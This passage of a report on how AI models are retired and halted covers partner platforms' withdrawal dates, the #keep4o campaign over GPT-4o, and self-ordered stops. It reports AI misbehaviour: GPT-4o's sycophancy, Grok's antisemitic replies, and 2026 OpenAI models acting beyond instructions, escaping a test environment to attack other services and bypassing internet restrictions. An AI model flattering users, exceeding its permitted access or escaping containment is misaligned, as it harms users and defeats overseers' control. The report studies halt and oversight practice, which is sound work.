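| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | Copilot, 6 May 2026 (40) | Databricks, 9 October 2026 (116); Bedrock, 14 October 2026 (121) |
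| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | Copilot, 17 February 2026 (169) | Bedrock, 8 January 2027 (156) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | | Bedrock, 8 April 2027 (129) |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 14 January 2027 | Foundry Standard, 31 March 2026 (289); other Foundry deployments, 1 October 2026 (105) | Fine-tuned versions on Foundry, 1 October 2027 (260) |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | Foundry, 14 October 2026 (92) | Azure Government, 14 October 2027 (273) |
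| o3 | 11 December 2026 | Foundry, 16 October 2026 (56) | |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | Copilot, 17 February 2026 (297) | Foundry, 6 February 2027 (57) |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | | Foundry, 15 May 2027 (44) |

Databricks was due to stop offering GPT-5 on the same day as OpenAI, the only exact match among the cases here. Even for GPT-5, the dates at Copilot and Foundry are almost a year apart.

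### Partners that stop first

GitHub removes models from Copilot well before their developers retire them. On 17 February 2026 it removed Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Their developers announced only in June that they would retire these models, so GitHub can't have been following published retirement schedules. It removed Sonnet 4 on 6 May, three weeks after Anthropic announced that it would retire the model in June.

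Copilot users lost access to these models, but the models kept running elsewhere, much as GPT-4o did after it left ChatGPT's menu. Copilot's retirement dates are poor evidence of how fast anyone can stop a model, because GitHub only had to stop offering these models.

A reseller can withdraw a model even sooner. According to T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement*, the German IT company will stop offering Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on 30 November 2026 and suggests their newer versions as replacements. Anthropic has promised not to retire any of the three before June 2027. Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, so T-Systems' customers will have had it for at most about four months.

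### Partners that keep serving

Bedrock has the longest gap between Anthropic retiring a model and the platform withdrawing it. Customers in four regions could use Claude Sonnet 3 until 13 November 2026, 480 days after Anthropic retired it, and customers in Canada had another two weeks. Anthropic's retirement notice of January 2025 does not indicate that the model would remain available on Bedrock.

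For recent Claude models, the gap between retirement by Anthropic and removal from Bedrock comes almost entirely from the companies' different notice periods. Anthropic gives about 60 days, while AWS gives six months, starting on the day of Anthropic's announcement or some days later. The gap is therefore roughly four months plus any delay before AWS starts its notice period. AWS put Sonnet 4 into the legacy state on the day of Anthropic's announcement, and the gap was 121 days. It waited eight days with Sonnet 4.5 and 33 with Opus 4.1, which produced gaps of 129 and 156 days. If both companies keep their present notice periods, a Claude model with a six-month legacy period will normally stay on Bedrock for about four months after Anthropic retires it.

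The longest extension for GPT-4.1 is in Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US public bodies. Microsoft lists the model there until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's shutdown and a year after the retirement date in Microsoft's commercial cloud. Azure Government has fewer models, and Microsoft usually supports only one version of each at a time. Replacing that version probably affects every agency that uses it, which may be why Microsoft takes longer.

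Databricks offered Sonnet 4 until 9 October 2026, almost four months after Anthropic stopped and five days before Bedrock did. That timing would fit if Databricks gets Claude through Amazon's cloud, though its policy does not name its supplier. If Databricks does get Claude that way, Anthropic would have needed to act through AWS to stop Databricks from selling the model.

A model may keep running after a partner stops serving it to the public. AWS allows private arrangements that could keep a model available for longer, much as OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Neither company publishes how many customers have such an arrangement.

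### Why the dates differ

When a model retires on another company's platform depends mostly on who operates the servers. Anthropic can apply its dates to Claude Platform on AWS because it runs that service, even though the customers are Amazon's. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the partner runs the model, so the partner's engineers must act to retire it. Claude on Foundry is a partial exception because Microsoft published its own dates for models that Anthropic operated.

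The partners have also made commitments to their own customers. AWS promised Bedrock customers at least 12 months with a model and six months' notice, and it would have to break that promise to follow Anthropic's 60-day notice period. Microsoft sells GPT-5 with an 18-month life. OpenAI later decided to shut the model down in December, but that didn't change what Microsoft had told its customers. The contracts between the developers and the cloud companies probably say how long a partner may go on serving a model, but they aren't public.

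Reserved capacity makes abrupt changes harder, because a customer with a provisioned deployment has paid for a fixed amount of computing power and often depends on the model for something important. Microsoft does not upgrade these customers automatically. They get access to the replacement about 30 days before the old model retires, and can either have Azure move their traffic, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, or build a second deployment and switch to it themselves. AWS stops selling new reserved capacity when a model enters its legacy period, the stage before retirement.

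Provisioned capacity does not fully explain the two GPT-4o dates, because Microsoft also postponed the date for Global Standard and Data Zone Standard deployments, which it could have upgraded automatically. Microsoft more likely retired GPT-4o early on regional Standard deployments because it needed the chips. It says new models reach regional deployments last, as old models retire and it reallocates their capacity. GPT-5.1 wasn't available on regional Standard deployments anywhere before GPT-4o retired there. Afterwards it was available in all eight regions where GPT-4o had been.

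Like Google's redirection of Gemini requests, automatic upgrades spare customers an outage, which makes it easier for a partner to retire a model early. Microsoft may upgrade a deployment before the new model is separately available in that region, so some customers have to test it elsewhere first. It scheduled the GPT-4o upgrades region by region, to begin on 9 March and finish by 31 March. That 22-day schedule was a cautious plan for a routine change, so it is weak evidence of how fast Microsoft could stop the model if it had to.

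Databricks also uses redirection to make up for short notice from developers. It normally gives customers 30 or 90 days' notice. If a developer gives only two weeks, Databricks sends requests to a similar model for the rest of the 30 days, after which requests fail. The replacement has to cost the same and work with the customer's existing code, so the change is usually a small step between versions. Databricks retired Google's Gemini 3 Pro on reserved capacity on 26 March 2026 and redirected requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro for 73 days, until 7 June.

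Resellers and products such as Copilot have the most freedom to drop a model because they don't promise their users a particular one for a year. They also have reason to, since every extra model makes the menu longer and gives them more to test and support.

### Whether a developer can force a partner's date

A developer apparently can't decide alone when its model is routinely retired from Bedrock or Google Cloud. Anthropic's documentation leaves the schedule to these platforms. On Bedrock, the developer can at least start the process, because AWS describes the model provider as the one who moves a model to the legacy state. AWS then runs its minimum period, and the developer can somewhat influence how many customers stay by raising the price in the extended phase.

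The older Bedrock rules, like Anthropic's own, have no safety exception. Read literally, they would require a dangerous model to stay on Bedrock for six months. Anthropic's private contract with Amazon may let it demand that Amazon stop offering a model immediately, but customers and regulators cannot tell from the public terms whether it does.

GPT-6.1 Sol is the only model for which AWS, in its policy, adopts the developer's notice periods, with their exceptions for safety and compliance. OpenAI could therefore in principle shorten the time on Bedrock by shortening it on its own API. AWS promises a year for GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as OpenAI's most capable model, and states no exceptions. There is no obvious reason for a developer to want a safety exception for one model and not for its most capable one, so the difference probably reflects commercial negotiations rather than a judgement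 about risk.

On Databricks, a developer seems able to have its model retired early. Databricks accepts that a developer may set an earlier retirement date than its own, and offers customers a substitute rather than more time with the old model. Microsoft decides when to retire the models it sells. It reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency, with shortened notice, if the model has security or compliance problems, but its public policy doesn't specify whether OpenAI can require this. OpenAI may be able to set how long a model is planned to stay on Foundry, if it was responsible for the change from 18 months to 12.

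These terms mostly concern planned retirements, and a partner can stop a model much earlier than the terms suggest. In *Claude Fable 5*, AWS promises Bedrock customers that the model will not reach end of life before 9 June 2027. AWS launched the model there on 9 June 2026, and the US government ordered it switched off before the end of that month.

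## GPT-4o in ChatGPT: removed, restored, removed again

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI released it in May 2024, removed it from the app on 7 August 2025, promised a day later to bring it back, and removed it again on 13 February 2026. Between the two removals, some users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to keep it. This is probably the clearest case so far of customers making a developer restore a withdrawn model.

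### The first removal

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quoted release notes in which OpenAI retired eight older models at once, with no deprecation period. Each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5. Conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5, so someone who had used GPT-4o for months could return to the same conversation and get answers from a different model.

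Willison explains that GPT-5 was partly meant to spare people from choosing between models such as GPT-4o and o3 in ChatGPT's model picker. Many had never changed the default and so had not seen what newer models could do. GPT-5 chose the underlying model itself, depending on the question. Developers could still call GPT-4o through the API, so OpenAI had only removed it from a menu, which is the easiest kind of withdrawal to reverse.

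Complaints began within hours. Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that a student told Altman GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for creative work and roleplay, and found that GPT-5's differences in those areas got in the way. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English reactions, describes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

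Some of the anger was about GPT-5 itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), Altman admitted that the automatic switcher had made the new model perform significantly worse at times. Restoring GPT-4o was a quick way to calm people who mainly wanted a model that worked.

At about 11:54 Pacific time on 8 August, roughly a day after the launch, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, its $20-a-month plan, and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Subscribers at first had to turn on a setting to see the old model. On 12 August OpenAI put it back in the menu by default for every paying tier, from Plus to the business and education plans, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported. Altman promised "plenty of notice"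 if OpenAI ever removed it again.

He also conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, in a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. According to the newsletter *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*, he called the abrupt removal of older models "a mistake". Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that customers were cancelling their plans when OpenAI reversed its decision.

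OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Free users, who had lost it as their default model on 7 August, did not get it back.

### Six months on conditions

Even paying users did not get quite the same service back. On 2 September OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through an emotional conversation. From then on, a subscriber could select GPT-4o and still get some answers from another model. In effect, OpenAI had partly withdrawn GPT-4o from the topics it had most reason to worry about.

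At a livestreamed Q&A in October, users asked about GPT-4o more than anything else. Altman replied that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want. He promised to keep it available to paying adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

The following month OpenAI emailed API customers to announce the end of chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias for the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, which was newer than the dated snapshots. VentureBeat (2025) reported that customers had about three months to move and that access would end on 16 February 2026; Wu dates the removal to 17 February. A spokesperson stressed that OpenAI had no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT itself, but the company announced one by the end of January.

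The alias mattered because nothing replaced it. OpenAI had said in March 2025 it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version to a dated model. When Wu wrote in August 2026, OpenAI had still not released one, and the newest fixed snapshot dated from November 2024. ChatGPT users who moved to the API after February could therefore reach only an older version of GPT-4o than the one they knew. OpenAI plans to shut down the last of the fixed snapshots in January 2027.

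### The second removal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other models. That was 15 days' notice, which is hard to call "plenty" when OpenAI's rule for preview models in the API allows about as little. OpenAI later gave more notice for models with smaller followings. According to its *Model release notes*, OpenAI announced on 28 May that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90.

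Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task, until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. OpenAI moved old conversations to newer models, along with custom GPTs that relied on a retired model. It did not change ChatGPT's voice and image features, which run on models with a similar base to GPT-4o, although OpenAI describes them as different models.

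In its announcement, OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not explain which users it had counted. If it counted everyone, the total included free users, who could not select the model, and the share among people who could would have been higher. OpenAI had also reduced the model's use by making GPT-5 the default. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000, though fewer people use the app on any one day.

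The intervals in the whole episode work out as follows.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First removal, 7 August 2025 | Altman promises a return, 8 August | 1 |
| First removal | GPT-4o back by default for all paying users, 12 August | 5 |
| Back by default | Second removal announced, 29 January 2026 | 170 |
| Announcement | Second removal, 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| First removal | Second removal | 190 |
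| First removal | End in business customers' custom GPTs, 3 April 2026 | 239 |

OpenAI took 190 days to withdraw GPT-4o from ordinary paying users and almost eight months to remove it from ChatGPT entirely. The technical work of removal took almost none of that time, and for nearly all of it OpenAI kept serving the model after having already tried to retire it.

### Why users resisted

Lai collected the English-language posts on X with the #keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts, which two researchers read and coded. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% expressed both. One user had named the assistant Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another, who ran a creative business, called losing the model without notice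 a huge blow.

Neither kind of dependence fully explains why people demanded rights as well as expressing grief. Lai tested whether the loss of choice contributed. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of the rest, but they were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Just over half of the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms such as "forced" made claims about rights, though 31 posts are too few to support a firm conclusion. A company that wants a quieter retirement might infer that it should offer notice and an option to stay on the old model, though it could offer neither in an emergency halt.

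Wu followed the campaign for longer, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, and gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Some 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two headings:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
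| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Practical help and a shared history of working together | 11% |

In 46% of the posts with explicit demands, users asked OpenAI to account for its decisions. In 42% they asked for the model itself, and in only 1% for compensation or a similar remedy. These figures are provisional because Wu has not finished checking the coding of demands. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, using a sample of 200 posts that one other person recoded.

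*Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)*, a study of psychological safety across GPT models, interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. Posts on X support only part of that interpretation. Attachment is the most common reason in both samples, but in more than a quarter of the posts that gave reasons in Wu's sample, users complained that nothing else did the job. People may also misreport their motives, in either direction. A hashtag attracts people who already agree with it, so neither study can show how the rest of GPT-4o's users felt.

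The most detailed claims about practical dependence come from Duchesne and Xu (2025), who disclose that they belong to the campaign and benefit from the model themselves. For *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, they surveyed 645 people in December 2025, recruiting them through the hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Of the GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 65% described the model as a significant or essential aid. Nine in ten of the current users in that group had looked for a substitute, and 95% of those who looked had not found an adequate one. People who had happily moved to GPT-5 had little reason to answer, so the percentages can't be generalized to all GPT-4o users. But even if only a few people depend on the model this much, removing it overnight would harm them.

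The campaign also had a political side. Duchesne and Xu prepared their report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. Petitions gathered more than 20,000 signatures, one of them demanding "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". According to Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026), thousands joined an invitation-only Reddit community, r/4oforever, and some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Lai suggests that few of them talked of switching to another company because they saw their companion as tied to OpenAI's model. If they could not take it elsewhere, they could only press OpenAI to give it back.

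### OpenAI's reasons and its critics'

In announcing the second removal, OpenAI gave product reasons and did not mention harm. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let users adjust how warm ChatGPT sounded. According to OpenAI, most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

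The Wall Street Journal reported another reason, according to The Decoder. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain and preferred to push users towards safer models. Altman spoke more openly about the problem than OpenAI had in its announcement. Geo News' *Reason behind OpenAI's GPT-4o retirement on Feb 13* quoted him as acknowledging that the issues around the model were "no longer an abstract concept".

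When OpenAI announced the retirement, it faced nearly a dozen lawsuits centred on GPT-4o, according to *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The plaintiffs claimed that the model had drawn users into delusions and, in some cases, towards suicide, but no court had yet ruled on these allegations. In early February a California judge consolidated 13 suits involving ChatGPT users. More suits followed after GPT-4o was withdrawn. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October, though these make a variety of accusations, many of them similar to claims that Meta had recently settled.

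The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. That count is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks, because the model was the default in the most popular chatbot for well over a year and would turn up in most cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. The model's training is better evidence. OpenAI showed users pairs of answers millions of times and trained updates on the ones they preferred, which rewards a model for pleasing people. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

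At least one OpenAI employee thought the campaign was itself a reason to retire the model. In November 2025 a researcher who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon. He later apologised for the wording but stood by the argument, which VentureBeat set out. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give people what they liked, and users grew so attached to it that they fought its removal. A model that was better at pleasing people would therefore be harder to withdraw, even if it had no aim of its own and even if pleasing people was what made it harmful.

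Resistance to a model's retirement is weak evidence that the model harmed its users. People also campaign to keep things that are good for them, and Lai places #keep4o alongside earlier protests such as #SaveTikTok and the Reddit blackouts, which did not involve users falling in love with the product. If every protest counts as proof of unhealthy attachment, no user can object to a retirement without strengthening the case for it. About 13% of the posts with demands in Wu's sample objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional, or to similar attempts to discredit them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and called getting rid of it "evil".

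The argument still holds in a narrower form. Users' attachment to a model makes it harder to withdraw, whether or not the attachment is harmful, because the company faces the same cancelled subscriptions and bad publicity. A developer that finds a serious fault in a model will face more resistance to withdrawing it if users are attached to it.

### Whether users could bend a withdrawal made for safety

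OpenAI presented the August removal as a way to simplify the model menu and reversed it for business reasons, so the episode is poor evidence of what a company would do with a model it had declared dangerous. But OpenAI already had doubts about GPT-4o's safety. Shortly before launching GPT-5, it acknowledged, in a post that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. According to Wu, it also listed less unhealthy emotional reliance than with GPT-4o among GPT-5's improvements. The Decoder says the August removal followed public reports of psychotic episodes.

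In restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI went on selling a model whose safety it had publicly questioned. If safety was part of its motive for removing the model in August, users overturned a safety measure in about a day. Harrison Dupré reports on one family that believes the reversal contributed to a death. Austin Gordon, who was 40, stopped using ChatGPT for several days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. According to the family's lawsuit, he returned when OpenAI restored the old model, told it that he felt he had "lost something", and later killed himself. The suit can't establish that he would have lived if OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o, but it describes the kind of user for whom a reversal could matter most.

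OpenAI gave way over which models appeared in the menu, but it kept automatically switching sensitive conversations, including those with people in distress, to a different model. It had introduced this measure for reasons close to safety, and the campaigners hated it. In Wu's sample, 21% of the posts with demands opposed changes of this kind, including new safety restrictions. Among the people in Duchesne and Xu's survey who had left ChatGPT, 97% gave the switching as one reason. They still described it as a current problem in December, more than two months after Turley had confirmed it.

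The second removal may have held because several things had changed by February. The most important was probably the number of people affected. In August, OpenAI had taken the default model away from nearly everyone at once and replaced it with one that was misbehaving. In February, it removed an option that few people still selected, after two rounds of changes to the replacement in response to their complaints. Altman had made GPT-4o's return depend on usage from the start, and usage had fallen sharply. Threats to cancel must have carried less weight from so small a share of customers.

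With 13 lawsuits before a judge, a second reversal would have been much harder to defend, because restoring the model after announcing its retirement would have given the plaintiffs an argument. OpenAI has not publicly given this as a reason, and it had planned the retirement before the judge consolidated the cases, but its lawyers almost certainly knew about the suits already filed.

Advance notice probably did less to soften the protest than it seems. OpenAI gave some warning the second time, which by Lai's reasoning should have helped, yet Wu found that posting under the hashtag was higher around the February retirement than at its August peak. The announcement gave campaigners two weeks to organise. They protested more than in August but won no concessions, so the amount of protest alone can't have decided the outcome either time.

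Restoring GPT-4o may also have made its second removal more painful. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities for users of AI companions, found that people who believe a company could undo a change tend to get stuck in long efforts to fix it, while those who choose to end the relationship themselves and see the ending as final find closure more easily. Because OpenAI had reversed the first removal within a day, GPT-4o's users had good reason to try to reverse the second.

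Users could never stop OpenAI from removing the model. They could only make it harder to keep the model offline afterward. In an emergency, user resistance would therefore be more likely to shorten a halt than to delay its start. It could still slow the decision to halt the model if executives remembered August 2025 and hesitated.

A developer could protect a halt by deciding in advance who may lift it. O'Brien and colleagues propose a moratorium until an independent review approves redeployment, which would do this. There was no such review in August 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive announced GPT-4o's return in a reply on Reddit.

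## Stops that developers ordered themselves

OpenAI hurriedly withdrew one version of GPT-4o because an update had made it flatter people. It did so without an order from a court or government, a little over three months before it first removed the model from ChatGPT. Elon Musk's xAI also chose to switch off part of its Grok chatbot in July 2025, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models at least three times in 2026. These stops resemble an emergency halt more closely than retirements do, because each company had found a problem in a system that was already running. Most of the timings come from the companies, which choose what to publish.

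### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI released five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in about a year. Its late April 2025 update combined several changes, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to raise) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

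According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers thought before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the results looked good in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It overrode the testers' doubts because the trial users liked the model, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". The A/B tests were unlikely to expose the problem because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause it.

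OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Over the next two days it monitored usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began moving all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT back to the previous version. This took around 24 hours, which OpenAI said it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

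Some users had the flattering version for up to five days. OpenAI spent about two days confirming there was a problem and about 24 hours replacing the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and stayed available throughout. The 24 hours are good evidence of how long OpenAI takes to replace its most popular model without interrupting the service, but weaker evidence of how fast it could stop the model, because a company willing to let ChatGPT fail for a few hours could refuse requests before the older version was ready.

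Changing the system prompt was faster because OpenAI did not have to load a different model. It suited a problem with the model's manner, which instructions can partly correct. It would work poorly for a model that gave dangerous technical help, because the model would still be able to give that help and users sometimes find ways around instructions.

OpenAI first explained the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which has no timeline and does not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and likened OpenAI's longer follow-up to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

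OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Its safety evaluations could already block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The promise applies to unreleased models. OpenAI did not commit to reversing a bad update within any particular time, so it could again spend two days watching one before reversing it.

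### Grok's replies on X

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people on the social network X when they mention it in a post. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that prepares posts for Grok and accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Some told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then made antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

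According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the faulty instructions ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the replies, so the replies stopped at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had noticed the bad replies that morning and begun investigating immediately. xAI therefore took at least three hours to stop the replies after noticing them, and possibly much longer. It has not said when it decided to stop them or how long the change took to work.

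xAI stopped only Grok's public replies on X. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that people could still talk to Grok privately. xAI deleted the offensive posts, according to Wccftech. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the account returned on Saturday 12 July, so the public replies were off for four days.

xAI did replace the model during those four days, but not because of the incident. Musk launched Grok 4 in place of Grok 3 on 9 July, a release that, according to PolitiFact, he had planned before the trouble started. xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". If so, it had no reason to withdraw the model, and turning off the replies was enough.

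xAI had an obvious interest in that explanation, since it was launching a new model the same week. It did have some evidence for it. The company ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove or change one part of a system at a time to find what causes an effect, and traced the behaviour to three lines in the instructions. That makes the lines a plausible trigger, but a model that turns to Hitler when told to match the tone of a post may have faults of its own. PolitiFact found that the factors experts blamed for Grok 3's behaviour seemed likely to persist in Grok 4.

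The explanation also changed during the week. On 9 July Musk blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts", meaning that people had manipulated it. Three days later xAI blamed the old instructions. It then removed the code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new system prompt. xAI could stop the replies on the first day because it did not need to know the cause. A company that waits for a diagnosis before stopping a system could easily leave it running for several more days.

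### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use an unreleased model that could work on a problem for long periods without supervision. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model did things that nobody had asked it to do and the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then restored limited access.

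OpenAI published this account on 20 July, after staff had been using the model again for "several weeks". It did not say when the pause began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it lasted or how quickly OpenAI reacted. OpenAI attributes the pause to "incidents like these", which suggests that it did not pause the model after the first one.

The pause could not undo what the model had already done. In one incident the model posted a research result on a public site, although OpenAI had told it to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other researchers had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries on the same benchmark cite it. xAI could delete Grok's posts from X, but people had already read them and taken screenshots.

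OpenAI paused some of its AI training after its models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and customer products continued during the two-week pause. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run when it described the pause on 18 August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It reviewed jobs one by one before letting them resume, and a significant number involving Astra, the model it released in September, were still on hold until they could run in more secure environments.

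The third pause of the year began with a training run on 20 September, in which an AI agent gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not intended. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and tool use means letting it do things such as running code or searching the web.

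OpenAI appears to have taken about five days to extend the pause from one run to all of them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The article links the pause to that disclosure, while OpenAI's own report gives the 20 September run as the reason. Both may have played a part, since a company has more reason to stop everything once its problem is public.

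The pause probably did not cut off customers who used OpenAI's most capable models with tools, although OpenAI's wording, read literally, included them. When OpenAI announced the end of the pause, it referred to resuming "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The wording of the pause did not cover less capable models or answers that involve no tools, so those presumably kept running inside the company as well.

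The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, which fits only if it counts from the incident on 20 September. If Condon's date for the decision is right, the wider pause lasted six days. OpenAI said it would never resume training the model involved in the incident.

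### How the stops compare

| Stop | Warning to decision | Decision to effect | Length | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 2 days after the rollout finished | Hours for the system prompt, about 24 hours for the rollback | No gap in service | The previous version of GPT-4o |
| Grok's replies, July 2025 | At least 3 hours, including the time to take effect | Not published | 4 days | Private chats |
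| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published, over by July | Other models |
| OpenAI training, summer 2026 | Not published | Not published | 2 weeks, longer for some work | Smaller runs, evaluations, customer products |
| The 20 September training run | About 2.5 hours from acknowledged alert to stop | Included in the 2.5 hours | Permanent | Other runs, for about 5 days |
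| All tool use and training of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | About 5 days | Not published | About 6 days | Less capable models, probably customer services |

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o without an outage because it had an earlier version that it trusted more and had been serving until a few days before. A developer can do this only if the fault is new and it has kept the older version and enough chips to run it. Ant Group leaves unused services deployed for rollbacks, which looks wasteful when nothing is wrong but makes such rollbacks possible. When the long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI had no earlier model that could do the same work safely, so it withdrew access until it had changed the model.

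An earlier version may also be better than the update it replaces but still flawed. In April, OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o, which removed the flattery that an update had added but left any older problems in place. In August, it criticised the same line of models for sometimes missing signs of delusion.

Speed also made the rollback easier for users to accept. They had only had the flattering version for a few days, so few had probably come to depend on it, and they got back a model they already knew. A developer that takes a year to find a dangerous flaw is more likely to meet the kind of resistance OpenAI met in August 2025.

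xAI's stop was easy for a different reason. Musk controlled both the chatbot and the site where it was causing trouble, so xAI did not have to persuade a partner, and most of Grok's other uses could continue. A company can stop a single feature like this only when the fault does not follow the model into everything else that uses it.

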